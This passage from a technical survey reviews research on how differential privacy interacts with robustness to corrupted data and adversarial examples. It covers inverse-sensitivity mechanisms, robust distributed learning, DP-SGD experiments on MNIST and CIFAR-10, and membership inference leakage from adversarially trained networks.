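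Asi and colleagues removed this loss with the inverse-sensitivity mechanism. For each possible answer t, it finds the smallest number of records, len(t), that one would have to replace for the robust estimator to return t. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

exp(−len(t) × ε/2)

Replacing one record changes len(t) by at most 1. The weight of each answer and the total of all weights therefore each change by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no probability changes by a factor of more than e^ε. The mechanism is accurate because a robust estimator gives a distant answer only if many records change, so that answer has a tiny weight.

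### The median as an example

Suppose a hospital wants to publish the median age of 1,001 patients, in whole years from 0 to 100. Of these patients, 490 are younger than 50, 21 are 50 and 490 are older, so the median is 50. There are 20 patients of each other age near 50.

An attacker has to replace at least 11 records to raise the median to 51, because 511 patients are younger than 51 and a median of 51 allows at most 500. Raising it to 52 takes 31 replacements and raising it to 53 takes 51. Lowering it by the same amounts takes as many replacements. So an attacker who replaces 10 records cannot move the median, and one who replaces 30 can move it by at most one year.

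Laplace noise scaled to the median's sensitivity would be useless here. If 501 patients were aged 0 and 500 were aged 100, replacing one record could move the median by 100 years, so at ε = 0.1 the noise would need a scale of 1,000 years.

The inverse-sensitivity mechanism does far better on the actual data. At ε = 0.1 it gives the answer 50 a weight of 1, 49 and 51 a weight of e^(−0.55) = 0.58 each, and 48 and 52 a weight of 0.21 each. Dividing each weight by the total of all weights gives that answer's probability, so the mechanism is exactly right 35% of the time and within two years 91% of the time. At ε = 1 it is exactly right 99% of the time. On the unusual dataset with patients aged only 0 or 100, the mechanism is just as private but its answers are unreliable.

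The private median is also robust, as the first conversion implies. At ε = 0.1, its chance of being wrong by more than two years is 8.7%. If an attacker replaces 10 records, that chance is at most 24%.

### How general is the conversion?

The theorem of Asi and colleagues requires the robust estimator to tolerate a fraction of corrupted records of at least

τ = 2(d × ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / (nε)

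Here d is the number of quantities to estimate, R limits the size of the estimate, α₀ is a precision no larger than α, and n is the number of records. The private estimator's error is then at most 4α, except with probability 2β.

With n = 10,000, ε = 0.5, R/α₀ = 1,000 and β = 0.01, a robust estimator of a single number must tolerate 47 corrupted records. An estimator of 1,000 numbers would have to tolerate about 27,700, more than the 10,000 in the dataset. Neural networks often have millions of parameters, so this theorem is of little use in training them.

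Asi and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the best possible private estimator and the best possible robust estimator have the same error up to a constant factor when estimating one quantity or a small, fixed number of quantities. For this comparison, the robust estimator must tolerate corruption in a fraction of about ln(n)/(nε) of the records.

The mechanism may take too long to run, because for each possible answer it has to find the smallest change to the data that would produce that answer. This is easy for a median but can be very hard for other estimators. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, independently proposed the same conversion and found efficient versions for some important problems, including estimating the mean and covariance of Gaussian data in many dimensions. Their algorithms are private and tolerate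 a nearly optimal fraction of corrupted records.

### Corrupt machines and a curious server

Privacy and robustness conflict when nobody is trusted to hold all the data. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) consider n machines that each hold m records and could belong to different hospitals. A server trains a model by exchanging messages with the machines. The server follows the protocol but may try to learn about patients, so each honest machine must make its messages differentially private. Up to f machines, where f is less than n/2, are corrupt and may send anything.

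They proved that the error of any such method is at least of the order of

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of parameters, and G measures how much the honest machines' data differ from each other. The proof uses the task of estimating an average and assumes a small ε, at most about 1/√(n ln m) times a constant.

The first term is the penalty for privacy alone. The third is the penalty for robustness alone, which arises because the server cannot always distinguish a corrupt hospital from an honest one with unusual patients. The middle term is the extra penalty for requiring both.

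Allouah and colleagues derive the middle term from the fact that the server does not know which machines are honest, so its answer must be accurate for every group of n − f machines. They give one machine a private dataset and fill the others with constants. An answer accurate for every group then reveals the average of the private dataset fairly precisely. But earlier theorems limit how precisely a private method can reveal such an average, so they also limit how accurate the answer can be.

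The middle term is f/d times the first. With 10 corrupt machines and a million parameters, the extra error is a hundred-thousandth of the error from privacy alone. The conflict therefore exists but can be small for large models if the server combines the messages well.

Allouah and colleagues designed a method whose error matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor, for a class of well-behaved loss functions that excludes most neural networks. The server finds the group of n − f messages that varies least in its most variable direction, and averages those messages. With 100 machines, up to 10 of them corrupt, there are about 17 trillion groups to compare, so large systems would need a faster version. Taking the median of each coordinate is much faster, but the known upper bound on its error has an extra factor of d in the middle term.

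According to *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (2023), as the number of parameters grows, each participant has to send more data, and accuracy falls unless developers weaken the privacy guarantee or find more participants.

### Why the two results are compatible

The conversions between private and robust estimators assume a trusted server that sees the true records. The server can first limit the influence of corrupt records, then add randomness only to the final answer. If the server is not trusted to see the records, each machine adds noise to its messages before sending them, and the server must find corrupt messages among noisy ones.

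In the example of the median, suppose the patients do not trust the hospital, so each adds Laplace noise to his age before sending it. Ages can differ by 100 years, so at ε = 0.1 the noise needs a scale of 1,000 years. Ten dishonest patients each send the number 2,000. A trusted hospital that collected true ages would reject this number, but here about 70 honest patients also send numbers above 2,000. The ten false values raise the average of the noisy values by about 20 years and their median by about 10 years, whereas ten false records could not move the median of the true ages.

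The poisoning guarantee also depends on someone following the private procedure. In DP-SGD, a trusted developer clips the gradient of every record, including the poisoned ones. A corrupt machine can skip the clipping and noise and send any message, and the privacy of the honest machines' messages does not limit its influence. Allouah and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Li and colleagues that fits this explanation. It shows that when each participant adds noise to their own data, privacy and robustness do not interact if attackers can corrupt the data only before the noise is added.

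## Whether private training makes a model easier to fool

Although DP-SGD guarantees nothing about altered test images, it could still affect how easily an attacker fools the finished network. Most researchers who have tested this found that private networks were less robust than ordinary ones, though some found settings in which they were more robust. The argument for expecting harm runs as follows:

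1. DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise, so the network learns its task less well.
2. The finished weights contain random noise that has nothing to do with the task.
3. A network with such weights responds more strongly to small changes in its input.
4. An attacker therefore needs a smaller change to fool it.

The linear classifier with 3,072 weights of 0.01 shows how noise in the weights could help an attacker. With r = 8/255 in L-infinity, she could change its score by 0.96. Suppose private training adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 to every weight. The average weight is still about 0.01, but the absolute values of the weights now add up to about 78 instead of 31. The attacker can match the direction of each pixel's change to the sign of its weight, so she can change the score by about 2.4. On an unaltered image, the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

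But large weights alone do not make a classifier vulnerable. If a developer doubles every weight and the constant b, both the score and the attacker's effect on it double, so the same perturbations succeed as before. Vulnerability depends on how large the attacker's effect is compared with the score's distance from zero.

Learning less can even make a model harder to fool. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a classifier becomes vulnerable by relying on many weak features, so noise that prevented it from learning those features would make it more robust.

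### Evidence of harm on MNIST

Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained the same network on MNIST with and without DP-SGD. The private version used a noise multiplier of 1.3 and a clip norm of 1, which gives ε below 5. Under PGD with 40 steps, the two networks had these accuracies:

| L-infinity radius | Ordinary training | Private training |
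|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.14% | 96.53% |
| 0.1 | 80.44% | 60.89% |
| 0.2 | 10.15% | 4.36% |
| 0.3 | 1.00% | 0.23% |

The private network's lower accuracy on unaltered images (its clean accuracy) explains little of the gap at radius 0.1. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the ordinary network still got 81% right and the private one 63%. The gap narrows at larger radii only because both networks misclassify almost every image.

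Tursynbek and colleagues also estimated how far each test image lies from the nearest point where the network's answer changes. They treated the network as linear near the image and divided the difference between two labels' scores by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. This measures the attacker's effect relative to the score, so large weights alone do not distort the estimate. Private training reduced the average distance from 0.154 to 0.131 in L-infinity and from 1.965 to 1.654 in L2.

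On CIFAR-10, Tursynbek and colleagues reported a reduction in distance of about 11% in both norms. However, the averages cannot be right as published, because the L-infinity distance (0.268) is larger than the L2 distance (0.178), and the largest entry of a perturbation can never exceed its L2 length. The private network's clean accuracy was also 11.2 points lower, so the researchers considered it uninformative to compare accuracies under attack.

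The private MNIST network was also less accurate on images with non-adversarial corruption, averaging 74.73% across 31 kinds, compared with 90.72% for the ordinary network. Changing the brightness reduced the private network's accuracy to 27.62%, but the ordinary network's only to 96.71%. For several kinds of random pixel noise, though, the gap was barely larger than on clean images.

### Separating clipping from noise

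When Tursynbek and colleagues increased the noise multiplier, robustness to the one-step attack fell. It also fell when they lowered the clip norm while keeping the amount of noise fixed. They intended this second test to isolate clipping, but it did not, because shortening the gradients also makes noise a larger part of each update.

In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) trained two network designs on MNIST with noise multipliers of 0 (clipping without noise), 1.3, 2 and 3 and clip norms of 1, 3, 5 and 10. They attacked 1,000 test images that each network had classified correctly, so differences in clean accuracy could not directly affect the success rates.

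The table gives results for two L2 attacks. The boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and moves it gradually towards the original, using only the network's answers. Its columns show how often it succeeded within a radius of 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses gradients to search for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. It fooled the network on every image, and its columns show the size of the change, presumably as an average. LeNet is a standard small network, and the researchers designed the other one themselves.

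| Noise multiplier, clip norm | LeNet, boundary | LeNet, Carlini–Wagner | Own design, boundary | Own design, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.5% | 1.21 | 19.1% | 1.20 |
| 0, 1 | 38.0% | 1.11 | 19.5% | 1.41 |
| 0, 10 | 41.2% | 1.12 | 17.0% | 1.38 |
| 1.3, 1 | 38.5% | 1.06 | 21.6% | 1.37 |
| 3, 1 | 40.9% | 1.01 | 26.0% | 1.24 |
| 1.3, 10 | 57.2% | 0.83 | 86.9% | 0.45 |
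| 3, 10 | 91.5% | 0.15 | 93.6% | 0.50 |

Clipping without noise made LeNet somewhat easier to fool, but not the other network. Adding noise made the networks only slightly more vulnerable with a clip norm of 1, but far more vulnerable with a clip norm of 10. The results also depended on the radius, and at an L2 radius of 2, the boundary attack succeeded less often against private networks with a noise multiplier of 1.3 and a clip norm of 1 than against ordinary ones (75.7% versus 79.4% for LeNet, and 70.9% versus 83.2% for the other network).

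The clip norm has no effect on ε, which depends on the noise multiplier, the sampling probability and the number of updates. The networks with a noise multiplier of 1.3 therefore have the same privacy guarantee whether the clip norm is 1 or 10. But DP-SGD scales its noise to the clip norm, and Boenisch and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.05 throughout, so a clip norm of 10 added ten times as much noise to the weights at every update as a clip norm of 1. Most of the damage in the table comes from this extra noise.

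### Robustness that disappears under better attacks

Tursynbek and colleagues also found settings in which private training seemed to help. With a clip norm of 3, accuracy under the one-step attack stopped falling as the radius grew, and with still larger clip norms it levelled off at a higher value. They suggested that noise in the gradients helps training escape poor solutions, but such a plateau is also a warning sign of gradient masking.

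Boenisch and colleagues saw a similar plateau with PGD. When they attacked networks of their own design, trained with a clip norm of 10 and a noise multiplier of 2 or 3, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. These networks were among the easiest to fool with the boundary attack and the most vulnerable to PGD examples transferred from other networks at that radius, so their apparent robustness to PGD was due to masking.

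The researchers then deliberately looked for settings that produced gradient masking. One network, trained with a noise multiplier of 2 and a clip norm of 5, seemed more robust than the ordinary network under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which needed a change of 1.34 to fool it, compared with 1.20. But the boundary attack succeeded on 95.3% of images within an L2 radius of 1, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network. Most of the gradients inside the privately trained network were zero and the rest were extremely large, which explains why attacks that follow gradients did badly.

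Gradient masking probably does not explain every favourable result. With clipping alone, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed a larger change to the input to fool the researchers' own design than to fool its ordinary counterpart. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients, also succeeded less often against their design at a radius of 2.

Adversarial examples transferred better from ordinary networks to private ones than from private to ordinary. Examples made on private networks with clip norms of 1 or 3 transferred even better to other private networks. An attacker who knows that her target uses DP-SGD would therefore do better to train her substitute model with DP-SGD too.

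### The effect of the learning rate

In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) argued that private networks had proved vulnerable in earlier studies because the researchers had chosen poor settings. They started with a network that had learned general image features from ImageNet without labels, and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10. Every private model in the table has ε = 2. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with an L-infinity radius of 2/255.

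| Learning rate | Private, clean | Private, robust | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 84.36% | 75.45% | – | – |
| 1/128 | 87.33% | 78.92% | – | – |
| 1/64 | 89.45% | 81.03% | – | – |
| 1/32 | 90.76% | 80.96% | 94.23% | 79.32% |
| 1/16 | 91.76% | 78.87% | 94.31% | 79.57% |
| 1/8 | 92.50% | 72.77% | 94.38% | 74.18% |
| 1/4 | 92.54% | 58.29% | 94.46% | 66.20% |
| 1/2 | 92.70% | 26.97% | 94.60% | 55.87% |
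| 1 | – | – | 94.39% | 46.00% |
| 2 | – | – | 94.21% | 41.75% |
| 4 | – | – | 93.84% | 45.21% |

Changing only the learning rate moves the robust accuracy of privately trained models between 81.03% and 26.97%, without changing the privacy guarantee. A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would choose a rate of 1/2 and get the least robust model in the table. Large learning rates also harm the models trained without privacy, so noise cannot be the only cause of the drop.

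The most robust private model is 1.5 points more accurate under attack than the best ordinary one, but 4.9 points less accurate on clean inputs. The ordinary model trained at 1/16 is more accurate and more robust than six of the eight private models.

If every gradient is longer than the clip norm C, the clipped gradients and the noise are both proportional to C, so C and the learning rate affect the update only through their product. For the private models in the table, Bu and Zhang rescaled every gradient to length 1, which makes the product equal to the learning rate. They also tested a learning rate of 4 and a clip norm of 0.1, which other researchers had chosen for high clean accuracy. The product is 0.4, and the robust accuracy was 33.21%, between the values in the table for learning rates of 1/4 and 1/2.

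Their advice to combine a small clip norm with a large learning rate therefore means a rate that is large only relative to the clip norm. The most robust private model in the table used a learning rate 32 times smaller than the most accurate one did.

At larger radii, the private models tuned for robustness did much better than the ordinary ones. The private model with ε = 2 scored 68.85% at 4/255 and 39.63% at 8/255, while the ordinary one scored 53.56% and 8.14%. But Bu and Zhang had tuned both at 2/255, so the ordinary model might have done better at these radii with other settings. When they tuned for clean accuracy instead, the private models scored between 1.61% and 5.27% at 4/255, and the ordinary one scored 12.00%.

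Adversarial training without privacy did better than either, with 93.42% clean accuracy, 83.07% at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 66.99% at 8/255. Private training may help, but it is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

The CIFAR-10 results show none of the usual signs of masking. The multi-step attack lowered accuracy more than the one-step attack, accuracy fell almost to zero as the radius grew, and a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size (APGD, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack) gave nearly the same figures. But Bu and Zhang did not try an attack that works without gradients, and the radius in the table is a quarter of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

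Results on their other datasets were mixed. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing, private training had a clear advantage, even with settings meant for clean accuracy. Under APGD at 4/255, the ordinary network scored 53.41%, the private one with ε = 2 scored 67.13%, and the one with ε = 8 scored 73.71%. Clean accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower with privacy. On MNIST at 16/255, the private network with ε = 8 was more robust than the ordinary one, but the one with ε = 2 was less robust. On both datasets, the private network trained with less noise was more robust, which suggests that noise reduces robustness and that something else in private training, perhaps clipping, increases it.

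Bu and Zhang trained every layer of a standard image network to tell whether people were smiling in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. Under attacks of size 2/255, both the private and the ordinary versions were right less than 2% of the time. Bu and Zhang described the private networks as almost as robust as the ordinary ones, but neither kind was robust enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

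### A theorem about one parameter

Bu and Zhang also gave a theoretical reason why clipping could help. In their model, an input has d features. For the class +1, each feature varies around θ with standard deviation Ks. For the class −1, it varies around −θ with the smaller standard deviation s. The classifier adds up the features and a constant b, and answers +1 if the total is positive. Training adjusts only b. Under an L-infinity attack of radius r, the robust error is

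½ Φ((b − d(θ − r)) / (s√d)) + ½ Φ((−b − d(θ − r)) / (Ks√d))

where Φ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. The two terms are the errors on the classes −1 and +1. Raising b helps the more widely spread class +1 at the expense of the other. As r grows, the best value of b falls. With d = 2, θ = 1, s = 0.2 and K = 4, the formula gives:

| b | Best for radius | Error without attack | Error at r = 0.3 |
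|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0 | 0.19% | 7.7% |
| 1.00 | 0.075 | 0.21% | 4.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.43% | 1.9% |

In a simulation with ε = 15, Bu and Zhang found that DP-SGD learned roughly the constant b that is best for an attack radius of 0.075. They also proved that any b below the value that is best without an attack gives the most robust linear classifier at some radius. This holds however b was produced, so it applies to private training only if that training lowers b below that value.

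Their explanation of this is incomplete. In ordinary training, examples from the more widely spread class have larger gradients and pull b upwards. If the clip norm is very small, all gradients have the same length after clipping, and the two classes can balance at a lower b. But with equal numbers of examples and a common loss such as the logistic loss, they would then balance at every value of b. The argument therefore does not explain why training would stop at a robust value, though the simulation shows that it can.

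The theorem also does not refute the argument that private training makes a model easier to fool, because that argument depends on noise in the weights. The theorem treats the weights as fixed, and the researchers ignore the noise when they explain the effect of clipping.

### Theories with noisy weights

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed networks trained with DP-SGD, which adds noise to each weight at each update. Each input has two patches, one containing a vector u that identifies the class and the other containing random values. Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, which is the length of u divided by the standard deviation of that noise.

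They derived an upper bound on the loss for unaltered inputs and a lower bound on its expected value. Both bounds rise as the ratio falls, which supports the claim that noise makes a network learn its task less well. For an attacker with radius r in an Lp norm, the upper bound gains an extra term proportional to

(TC/m + √(Td) σₙ/m + √d σ₀) × r × d^(1 − 1/p)

Here T is the number of updates, C the clip norm, m the number of neurons per class, d the number of values in a patch, σₙ the standard deviation of the privacy noise, and σ₀ that of the initial weights. The bracket reflects how large the weights can grow. Clipped gradients contribute in proportion to T, and noise contributes in proportion to √T.

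The theorem does not establish Xu and Chen's conclusion that DP-SGD tends to increase the loss under attack, because it gives only an upper bound on that loss. The bound rises with the noise, but the loss itself could stay the same or fall. The bound cannot be used to compare private and ordinary training, because ordinary training has no clip norm to put into the formula. The formula also omits the learning rate, which made the largest difference in Bu and Zhang's experiments.

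Their experiments leave the same question open. On artificial data, the loss under attack rose with the noise for some groups of inputs. For real images, they trained private networks with ε = 3 and attacked them with PGD at 4/255. They lowered the feature-to-noise ratio by adding a border to each image and shrinking it back to its original size. As the padding ratio rose from 0% to 75%, MNIST accuracy fell from 97% to 86% without an attack and from 95% to 1% under attack. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 3% even without a border.

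The tables for real images don't include a network trained without privacy, so they don't show how much of this vulnerability comes from privacy. Shrinking a digit could make any network easier to fool, because fewer pixels make up the digit while the attacker can still change every pixel in the image by as much as before.

Noise can also improve learning, at least in theory. In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied similar two-layer networks in which the random patch is large compared with the informative one. They proved that ordinary gradient descent can fit the training data by memorising the random patches, which leaves a test error of at least 11%. Gradient descent with added noise can learn the informative patch and achieve good test accuracy if it is stopped early.

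This contradicts the claim that privacy noise must damage learning, but Shi and colleagues chose the task to show that such cases exist. Their method adds noise without clipping, and they analysed accuracy on unaltered inputs, not robustness. The theorem about ordinary training also requires the number of values in a patch to grow faster than the square of the number of training examples. MNIST is far from meeting this condition, with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images. Xu and Chen regard the two theories as complementary because their own theory concerns data with a moderate number of dimensions.

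### Pretraining on different images

Bu and Zhang's CIFAR-10 results depend on features learned from ImageNet, which includes all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Xu and Chen examined what happens when the pretraining data are less similar. In their model, the vectors that identify the two classes rotate towards or away from each other between pretraining and private training. Their upper bound on the loss rises with the angle of rotation, and they argue that pretraining could do worse than starting from scratch.

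They tested this by pretraining on upright images, then training privately and testing on rotated ones:

| Rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

ResNet-18 lost its whole advantage over the small network by 45°. This is a reason to doubt that results from ImageNet features will carry over to medical scans or other unusual images. These are clean accuracies, however, so they do not show whether robustness also falls.

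### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would compare private and ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy, because networks can often trade accuracy for robustness. The private models that looked best in Bu and Zhang's table may have made that trade. It cannot explain the MNIST results of Tursynbek and colleagues, whose private network was both less accurate and less robust, though they tried few settings.

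Private networks usually cannot reach the clean accuracy of ordinary ones, so to compare their robustness at equal clean accuracy, researchers would have to lower the ordinary network's accuracy, for example by stopping its training early. Bu and Zhang partly did this by measuring CIFAR-10 networks at different stages of training. They reported that no single ordinary network beat every private one on both clean accuracy and robustness. However, for each private network, there could still be a different ordinary network that beat it on both.

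A fair comparison also requires tuning the private and non-private networks equally carefully for the same goal. Boenisch and colleagues used one learning rate for every clip norm, which made large clip norms look especially harmful. Tuning on the private data also weakens privacy, because every trial run reveals a little more about the data. A developer can avoid this by choosing the settings on public data.

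The attacks should include some that do not use the target's gradients and some that transfer examples from a private substitute. A weak attack can bias the comparison toward either the private or the ordinary network. Masking made some of Boenisch and colleagues' private networks look robust, but on Fashion-MNIST the weaker attack overstated the ordinary network's robustness more. Replacing 20-step PGD with APGD lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 64.44% to 53.41%, but lowered the accuracy of the private network with ε = 2 only from 69.71% to 67.13%.

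Researchers should also include a network trained with clipping but no noise, and repeat each run with several seeds. None of these studies met all the conditions, but their results do show that private training does not always make a network easier to fool. They also show that a developer who tunes a private network for clean accuracy alone can end up with one that is very easy to fool.

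## Whether adversarial training reveals more about the training data

Adversarial training trains a network to give the same prediction throughout a small ball around each training example. The network must fit a patient's scan, for example, together with many slightly altered versions of it, which gives that scan more influence on the final parameters. Predictions may be less stable around scans outside the training data. A membership inference attacker can use this difference to infer whether a scan was in the training data, by altering it slightly and checking whether the network still classifies it confidently.

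In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal measured how much a network's confidence on an image depends on having trained on it. They removed ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class, from the training set, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on those images changed. Over six runs, the changes were larger for an adversarially trained network than for an ordinary one. The test covered only 60 of the 50,000 training images, and some of the change may come from the randomness of retraining.

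### Attacks on six defences

Song and colleagues used three versions of the attack:

- Apply a threshold to the network's confidence in the correct label.
- Alter the image with PGD first, within the radius used in training, then apply a threshold.
- For networks trained to have provable robustness, calculate the lowest confidence that the proof allows anywhere in the ball, and apply a threshold to that.

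They chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy. A real attacker would have to estimate those thresholds, for example with shadow models. Members and non-members counted equally, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Three of the six defences were forms of adversarial training. The first was the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. The second, the distributional method, replaces the fixed radius with a penalty that grows with distance. The third, the difference-based method, trains on the original images and adds a penalty if the network's output changes when they are adversarially altered. The L-infinity radius was 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for the other two datasets. Yale Face has 1,900 training photographs of 38 people in different lighting. The table shows the attack's accuracy on original and altered images.

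| Training | Yale Face, original | Yale Face, altered | Fashion-MNIST, original | Fashion-MNIST, altered | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.85% | 54.27% | 57.12% | 50.95% | 57.43% | 50.86% |
| PGD | 61.69% | 68.83% | 58.32% | 64.49% | 74.89% | 75.67% |
| Distributional | 62.23% | 64.07% | 57.35% | 59.49% | 67.16% | 64.24% |
| Difference-based | 58.06% | 65.59% | 57.02% | 58.83% | 61.18% | 67.08% |

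Under the better of the two attacks, every adversarially trained network leaked more than the ordinary one. The highest attack accuracy, 75.67%, is above the 73.1% that differentially private training with ε = 1 would allow. Altering the image does not help the attacker against ordinary networks, because they misclassify almost every altered image, whether or not it was in the training set. Adversarial training also raised the attack's accuracy on smartphone sensor data, from 55.36% to 60.13%.

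The other three defences train a network to reduce a proven upper limit on its loss within the ball. On Yale Face, all three increased the leak, and the attack's accuracy reached 76.05% in the worst case. But on Fashion-MNIST it was at most 52.67%, lower than for the ordinary network. These networks did not fit their training data well, with training accuracies between 75% and 90%, so they behaved almost the same on members and non-members.

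A robust training method increases the leak only if the network can fit the training data closely. Song and colleagues conclude that all six defences increase the risk, and a survey, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), repeats the claim for both empirical and certified defences, but the Fashion-MNIST results show that it is too general.

### How the leak grows with the radius

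Song and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three radii. The table gives each network's accuracy under adversarial attack at its training radius (8/255 for the ordinary network) and the accuracy of the better membership attack.

| Training radius | Test accuracy, no attack | Under attack, training images | Under attack, test images | Membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
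| 2/255 | 93.74% | 99.99% | 82.20% | 66.54% |
| 4/255 | 91.19% | 99.89% | 70.03% | 72.43% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.67% |

As the radius grows, the network still correctly classifies altered versions of nearly all its training images, but of fewer and fewer test images. At 8/255, this difference accounts for almost all of the leak. An attacker who calls an image a member whenever the network classifies its altered version correctly would be right about 96.08% of members and 53.39% of non-members, or 74.7% on average.

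Adversarial training also lowers ordinary test accuracy, which could itself make members easier to recognise. To separate the two effects, the researchers applied adversarial training to only part of the training set. As they raised the share from half of the images to three quarters and then all of them, test accuracy stayed at about 87%, but the better attack's accuracy rose from 67.20% to 72.22% and then 75.67%. The drop in ordinary accuracy therefore cannot explain the whole increase in the attack's accuracy.

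The leak grows with the radius only up to a point. In a test of one provable defence on a fifth of CIFAR-10, the attack was 71.50% accurate against the ordinary network. Its accuracy rose to 78.50% at a radius of 0.75/255, then fell to 72.69% at 1.5/255, where the network fit the training images less well.

### A case that can be solved exactly

In *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, Hayes (2020) showed that adversarial training can increase or decrease the leak, depending on the radius and the amount of data. He measured the leak by the loss gap, which is the average loss on new examples minus the average loss on training examples. The leak is proportional to the loss gap if the best attack threshold is the same for every record, which was roughly true in his experiments.

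In the simplest case, an input is a single number x that varies with standard deviation σ around μ for the class y = +1 and around −μ for the class y = −1. The classifier has one weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss is −y × w × x. Let m be the average of y × x over the n training examples. The average training loss is then −wm and the expected loss on new examples is −wμ, so the loss gap is w(m − μ).

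Ordinary training sets w to 1 if m is positive and to −1 if it is negative. In adversarial training, an attacker with radius r adds r|w| to the loss. The best weight is therefore 1 if m is above r, −1 if it is below −r, and 0 in between. Averaged over random training sets, the loss gaps are

ordinary gap = σ√(2/(πn)) × exp(−nμ²/(2σ²))

robust gap = ordinary gap × exp(−nr²/(2σ²)) × cosh(nrμ/σ²)

where cosh(z) is the average of e^z and e^(−z). Hayes gives a different formula for the robust gap, because he reverses the weight instead of setting it to 0 when m lies between −r and r. The correction changes the size of the gap but not whether it is larger or smaller than the ordinary one. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 1, the gaps are:

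| Training examples | Ordinary | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 0.128 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| 400 | 0.0054 | 0.0123 | 0.0200 | 0.0027 |

Adversarial training slightly reduces the leak with 25 examples but almost quadruples it with 400 examples and a radius of 0.1. This is because a weight of 1 gives training examples a higher loss than new ones when m is between 0 and μ, which lowers the average gap. Adversarial training sets the weight to 0 in many of these cases, so they no longer lower the gap. It also sets the weight to 0 when m is slightly negative, which reduces the gap, but m is rarely negative when there is plenty of data.

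At r = 0.2 the gap is smaller for any amount of data, but this is little advantage. An attacker with this radius can turn a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other, and Hayes accepts that the correct label would then change. With 400 examples, adversarial training sets the weight to 0 about 98% of the time, so the classifier usually learns nothing.

### More data and less overfitting

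Hayes found a similar pattern in real images. He trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, with and without adversarial training with perturbations of up to 8/255. With 200 to 500 training images, the robust networks resisted membership inference better than the ordinary ones. As he added data, both kinds leaked less, but leakage fell faster in the ordinary networks. More data therefore reduces the privacy risk of adversarial training, but can widen the gap with ordinary training.

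Reducing overfitting to the altered images can remove the difference. Song and colleagues added a regulariser to the loss, a term that makes the network's outputs for altered images resemble those for the originals. On Fashion-MNIST, it lowered the attack's accuracy from 64.49% to 51.49%, below the 57.12% for ordinary training. The network's accuracy under PGD rose from 68.06% to 78.65%, though its ordinary test accuracy fell from 90.88% to 86.98%. On Yale Face, the attack's accuracy fell only from 68.83% to 63.14%, still above the 55.85% for ordinary training.

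The Fashion-MNIST result shows that a network can be much more robust than an ordinary one without leaking more by this measure. Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict is fundamental. They suggest that Lp balls may contribute to the conflict by modeling attackers poorly, which may be one reason robustness carries over badly to new images.

### What average accuracy hides

An attack's average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed people. Suppose an attacker can identify 2% of members with certainty and learns nothing about anyone else. If half the people she tests are members and she calls all the others non-members, her accuracy is only 51%, although those 2% have no privacy.

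High average accuracy can also come from many uncertain guesses. The rule that labels an image a member when the CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies an altered version of it finds 96% of members, but it also flags 47% of non-members. If half the images are members, only 67% of the flagged images are members. The rule is more reliable for ruling images out, because 93% of the images it doesn't flag are non-members.

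The risk also varies by class. Song and colleagues' attack, which used images altered to target each wrong label in turn, inferred membership with 90.57% accuracy for pictures of cats but 68.88% for cars. They did not report how many members the attack could identify at a very low false positive rate, which would better measure the risk to the most exposed records.

Stronger attacks have appeared since 2019. In *Imitative Membership Inference Attack*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a small number of models to closely copy the target's behaviour. They report substantially better results than earlier attacks, using less than 5% of the computation that the best of those required. *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries* (2025) infers membership from the number of steps needed to turn a record into an adversarial example. This could work well against robust networks, because adversarial training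 makes training examples harder to turn into adversarial ones. The 2019 accuracies therefore probably understate the present risk, but better attacks could also reveal more about ordinary networks' training data, so they would not necessarily widen the difference between robust and ordinary networks.

### Reconstructing images from robust networks

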